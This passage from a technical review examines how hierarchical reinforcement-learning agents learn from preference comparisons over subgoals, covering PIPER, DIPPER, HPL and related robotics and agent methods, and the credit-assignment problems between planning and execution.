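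A script labels pairs of subgoal sequences, preferring the one that more often leaves the arm at the goal. Early in training neither sequence gets there, so the script picks a position that one of them reached and compares the two as if that had been the goal. This hindsight relabelling turns failed episodes into usable comparisons. A reward model is then trained on the labels with the usual Bradley-Terry loss to score each subgoal, and the high-level policy trains on those scores.

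PIPER clearly outperformed a non-hierarchical agent that learned from the same kind of labels. Both had one human demonstration to imitate on every task except the maze.

*Direct Preference Optimization for Primitive-Enabled Hierarchical RL* (Singh, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) introduces the follow-up method, DIPPER, which drops the reward model and trains the high-level policy directly on about 10,000 scripted comparisons per task. Its loss is close to that of Contrastive Preference Learning, with subgoals in place of actions. DIPPER did best on picking up, pushing and the kitchen task, but three other hierarchical methods beat it in the maze. It also beat PIPER, but the comparison left out PIPER's hindsight relabelling, which had sped up learning a good deal on two of the same tasks. It is therefore unclear which of the two full methods is better.

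At three to five seconds per comparison, people could supply 10,000 labels in 8 to 14 hours. That is practical, but neither method learned from human labels, and a person watching the arm would see its movements rather than the subgoals behind them.

### Preferences at three levels

*Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents Hierarchical Preference Learning (HPL), which keeps a single policy and compares its behaviour at several scales. HPL trains a language-model agent on text-based household tasks, online shopping and database queries. Each step is a text command, so even a short group of steps covers a lot of behaviour, as with iStar's turns.

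The preferred examples come from successful runs by a stronger model, GPT-4o. HPL builds three kinds of pair from them:

- **Trajectories:** the expert's whole run against a run by the agent with a worse outcome.
- **Steps:** at each step the agent takes over, and its version of the rest of the task competes with the expert's.
- **Groups:** a few consecutive commands, such as going to the fridge, opening it and taking an apple, against the same number of commands that the agent writes from the same point.

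The training loss is the behavior cloning loss plus a DPO term for each kind of pair. Training starts with short groups of actions where the expert is much better, then adds longer groups and groups where the expert's advantage is smaller. To measure that advantage, the method has the agent finish the task five times from the end of each version.

These are average scores out of 100 over the three benchmarks, for two sizes of model:

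| Training method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | 52.0 | 60.9 |
| Trajectory pairs | 55.4 | 63.5 |
| Step pairs | 55.5 | 63.8 |
| HPL, three equal groups per run | 58.5 | 65.2 |
| HPL, groups of three commands | 56.7 | 66.3 |
| HPL, cuts where the agent is unsure what to do next | 57.0 | 66.9 |
| HPL, cuts chosen by GPT-4o | 59.4 | 67.3 |

Of the three kinds of pair, removing group pairs hurt performance the most. The order of training also mattered. When HPL used all the groups from the start, the larger model lost 2.5 points, more than half its lead over step pairs, and the smaller model lost 1.2 points, about a third of its lead.

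### A good subgoal with poor execution

A high-level choice can lose a comparison because the low-level policy executed it badly. An agent may rightly decide to fetch wood, then miss the tree with its axe. If a judge prefers another episode because of the miss, training makes the agent less likely to decide to fetch wood.

An experiment in Minecraft gives an idea of how common this can be. In *Preference Goal Tuning*, Zhao, Lian and colleagues (2024) freeze an agent that takes its goal as a list of numbers, and use preferences, mostly scripted from task rewards, to adjust only those numbers. Over 17 short tasks, one agent's average relative improvement was 72 per cent. The median was 34 per cent, and the average is higher because success on one task rose from 1.2 to 7.4 per cent.

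They then gave the tuned goals to an agent that follows a separate planner. With the planner unchanged, success at crafting the hardest of five items from scratch rose from 38 to 65 per cent. So in roughly a quarter of attempts, the original agent failed but could have succeeded with the same planner and better execution. A judge of whole episodes would have counted those failures against the plan.

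Some training methods don't separate errors in choosing a subtask from errors in carrying it out. *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (Wulff, Tavella and colleagues, 2026) scores a robot's description of its next subtask together with the movement that follows, and uses the best and worst pairs to update only the model that writes the descriptions. If the description names the right block and the arm pushes another, the low score counts against the description. This suits the paper's goal of making the robot's words match its actions, but it would be a poor way to teach planning.

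One remedy is to replace the chosen subgoal in the stored data with the state the robot actually reached. If the high-level policy chose the far side of a door and the robot got stuck in the frame, the algorithm stores the door frame as the subgoal. The high-level policy then learns what reaching the frame leads to, and the failure doesn't count against the far side as a subgoal. *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes this use of relabelling in earlier hierarchical methods. One of them, HAC, did well in the maze in the DIPPER experiments but struggled on the harder tasks.

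Another option is to score a subgoal separately from its result. *Hi-Agent* (2025), which operates a phone, rewards its planner partly for the result and partly for how feasible a large vision-language model rates the subgoal, so a sound subgoal can keep some credit even when the tap misses.

A team with saved game states can also try each subgoal several times, but a few attempts may not show which is better. Suppose one subgoal leads to success 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent. With five attempts each, the worse subgoal has more successes 17 per cent of the time, and the two tie 20 per cent of the time.

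### Subgoals out of reach

The opposite problem arises when the judge prefers a subgoal the agent cannot reach. For example, the judge may prefer a route over a gap to a long way round, even though the agent can't jump yet.

PIPER and DIPPER both address this with the low-level policy's value $V^L(s,g)$, its expected return when pursuing subgoal $g$ from state $s$. PIPER adds a small multiple of this value to the script's score for each subgoal. The multiplier lies between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-4}$, while ending at the goal is worth a full point, so the added term in effect breaks ties, which are common when rewards are sparse. Removing this term hurt performance considerably in picking up and pushing, but only slightly in the other three tasks.

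DIPPER compares the low-level policy's value with $V^L_*$, the best value that any low-level policy could achieve. Write $d_t = V^L_*(s_t,g_t) - V^L(s_t,g_t)$ for the shortfall. With $+$ for the preferred sequence and $-$ for the rejected one, the loss is

$$\mathcal L = -\log\operatorname{sigmoid}\Big(\sum_t\big[\beta\log\pi^H(g^+_t\mid s^+_t)+\lambda d^+_t\big]-\sum_t\big[\beta\log\pi^H(g^-_t\mid s^-_t)+\lambda d^-_t\big]\Big)$$

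where $\pi^H$ is the high-level policy (its dependence on the final goal is left out here), and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are constants. Suppose the policy considers both sequences equally likely. If the winner's weighted shortfall is 2 higher than the loser's, the sigmoid is already 0.88, and training raises the winner's probability with a weight of only 0.12. If the shortfall is 2 lower, the weight is 0.88. Winning subgoals that the low-level policy can already handle therefore get about seven times the push.

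The formula doesn't penalize impossible subgoals. Even the best low-level policy would fail to reach a subgoal inside a wall, so the shortfall is zero. The term discourages subgoals that the robot could learn to reach but hasn't, whereas PIPER's version also penalizes impossible ones.

DIPPER still performed better with the term than without it, and its subgoals ended up closer to the positions the arm reached. The success rates are better evidence than this smaller gap, because a policy can also shrink the gap by choosing trivial subgoals. Singh and colleagues observed that when $\lambda$ was too large, the high-level policy kept choosing such subgoals and never reached the goal.

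### Comparisons that go stale

The low-level policy keeps learning, so a high-level choice that failed earlier in training may work later. This seriously harms ordinary hierarchical training, because the high-level policy learns from stored rewards collected with an older low-level policy.

PIPER recalculates the stored rewards with its current reward model, but the stored outcomes do not change, so the record still shows the arm missing a subgoal it would now reach. DIPPER has a similar limitation. Singh and colleagues describe its labels as stationary because they depend only on the positions the arm reached. But an earlier low-level policy produced those positions, so the labels can be out of date even though they never change. The paper's ablations do not vary the age of the comparisons.

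The obvious remedy is to collect fresh data. *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (2026) trains a planner and a controller together, runs them, keeps the trajectories that earn enough reward, and repeats the cycle. It uses rewards instead of preferences, but a team could collect new comparisons in each cycle.

Freezing the low-level policy, as in the Minecraft experiment, avoids the problem altogether, but the agent then can't acquire new abilities. If the frozen policy never succeeds at a task, there is no successful attempt to prefer.

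### A decisive action inside a subgoal

Suppose a robot has 150 steps to bring a mug to the table, and at step 90 its elbow knocks over a glass. The judge rejects the episode, so the high-level policy becomes less likely to choose that subgoal, even though it was a good one. The low-level policy gets full reward because the mug arrived, so neither level learns to avoid the glass.

Singh and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. People may prefer routes without collisions, which PIPER's script does not account for. They suggest adding a reward for safe trajectories and a second value function to steer the high-level policy towards safe subgoals, but have not tested either.

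Better subgoal boundaries are unlikely to be enough. Cutting at events keeps a subgoal from spanning two activities, but the elbow and the mug are part of the same activity. In the HPL results, dividing trajectories with GPT-4o scored only 0.4 points higher than the next best method for the larger model and 1.0 higher for the smaller. HPL also keeps its step pairs, so a single bad command can still be the dispreferred option in its own comparison.

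On real robots, a person can show where the policy is going wrong by taking over. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) treats each takeover as a preference for the person's action over the one the policy would have taken. A progress model finds the faulty stretch, and the algorithm gives it less credit even if the episode ends in success. Across five tasks, this raised average success by 24.5 per cent. Because the method relies on takeovers, it would miss mistakes that the person doesn't see coming.

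*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) compares trajectories on separate qualities instead of dividing them into subgoals. Annotators name the qualities they care about, such as speed or carefulness, and compare trajectories on each one. The robot that broke the glass could then be preferred for speed but not for carefulness. Across four real and two simulated tasks, the method beat training on success alone or on overall preferences by 38 percentage points. Each comparison still covers whole trajectories, so the reward model has to infer that carefulness was lost at step 90.
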